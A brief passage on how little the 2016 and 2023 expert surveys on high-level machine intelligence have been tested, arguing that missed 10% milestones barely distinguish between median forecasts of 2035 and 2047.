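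HLMI forecasts have barely been tested. The 2016 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and it did not arrive, as respondents thought most likely. The 2023 survey gives a 10% chance by 2027. If HLMI has not arrived by then either, that will be almost as consistent with a median forecast of 2047 as with one of 2035.
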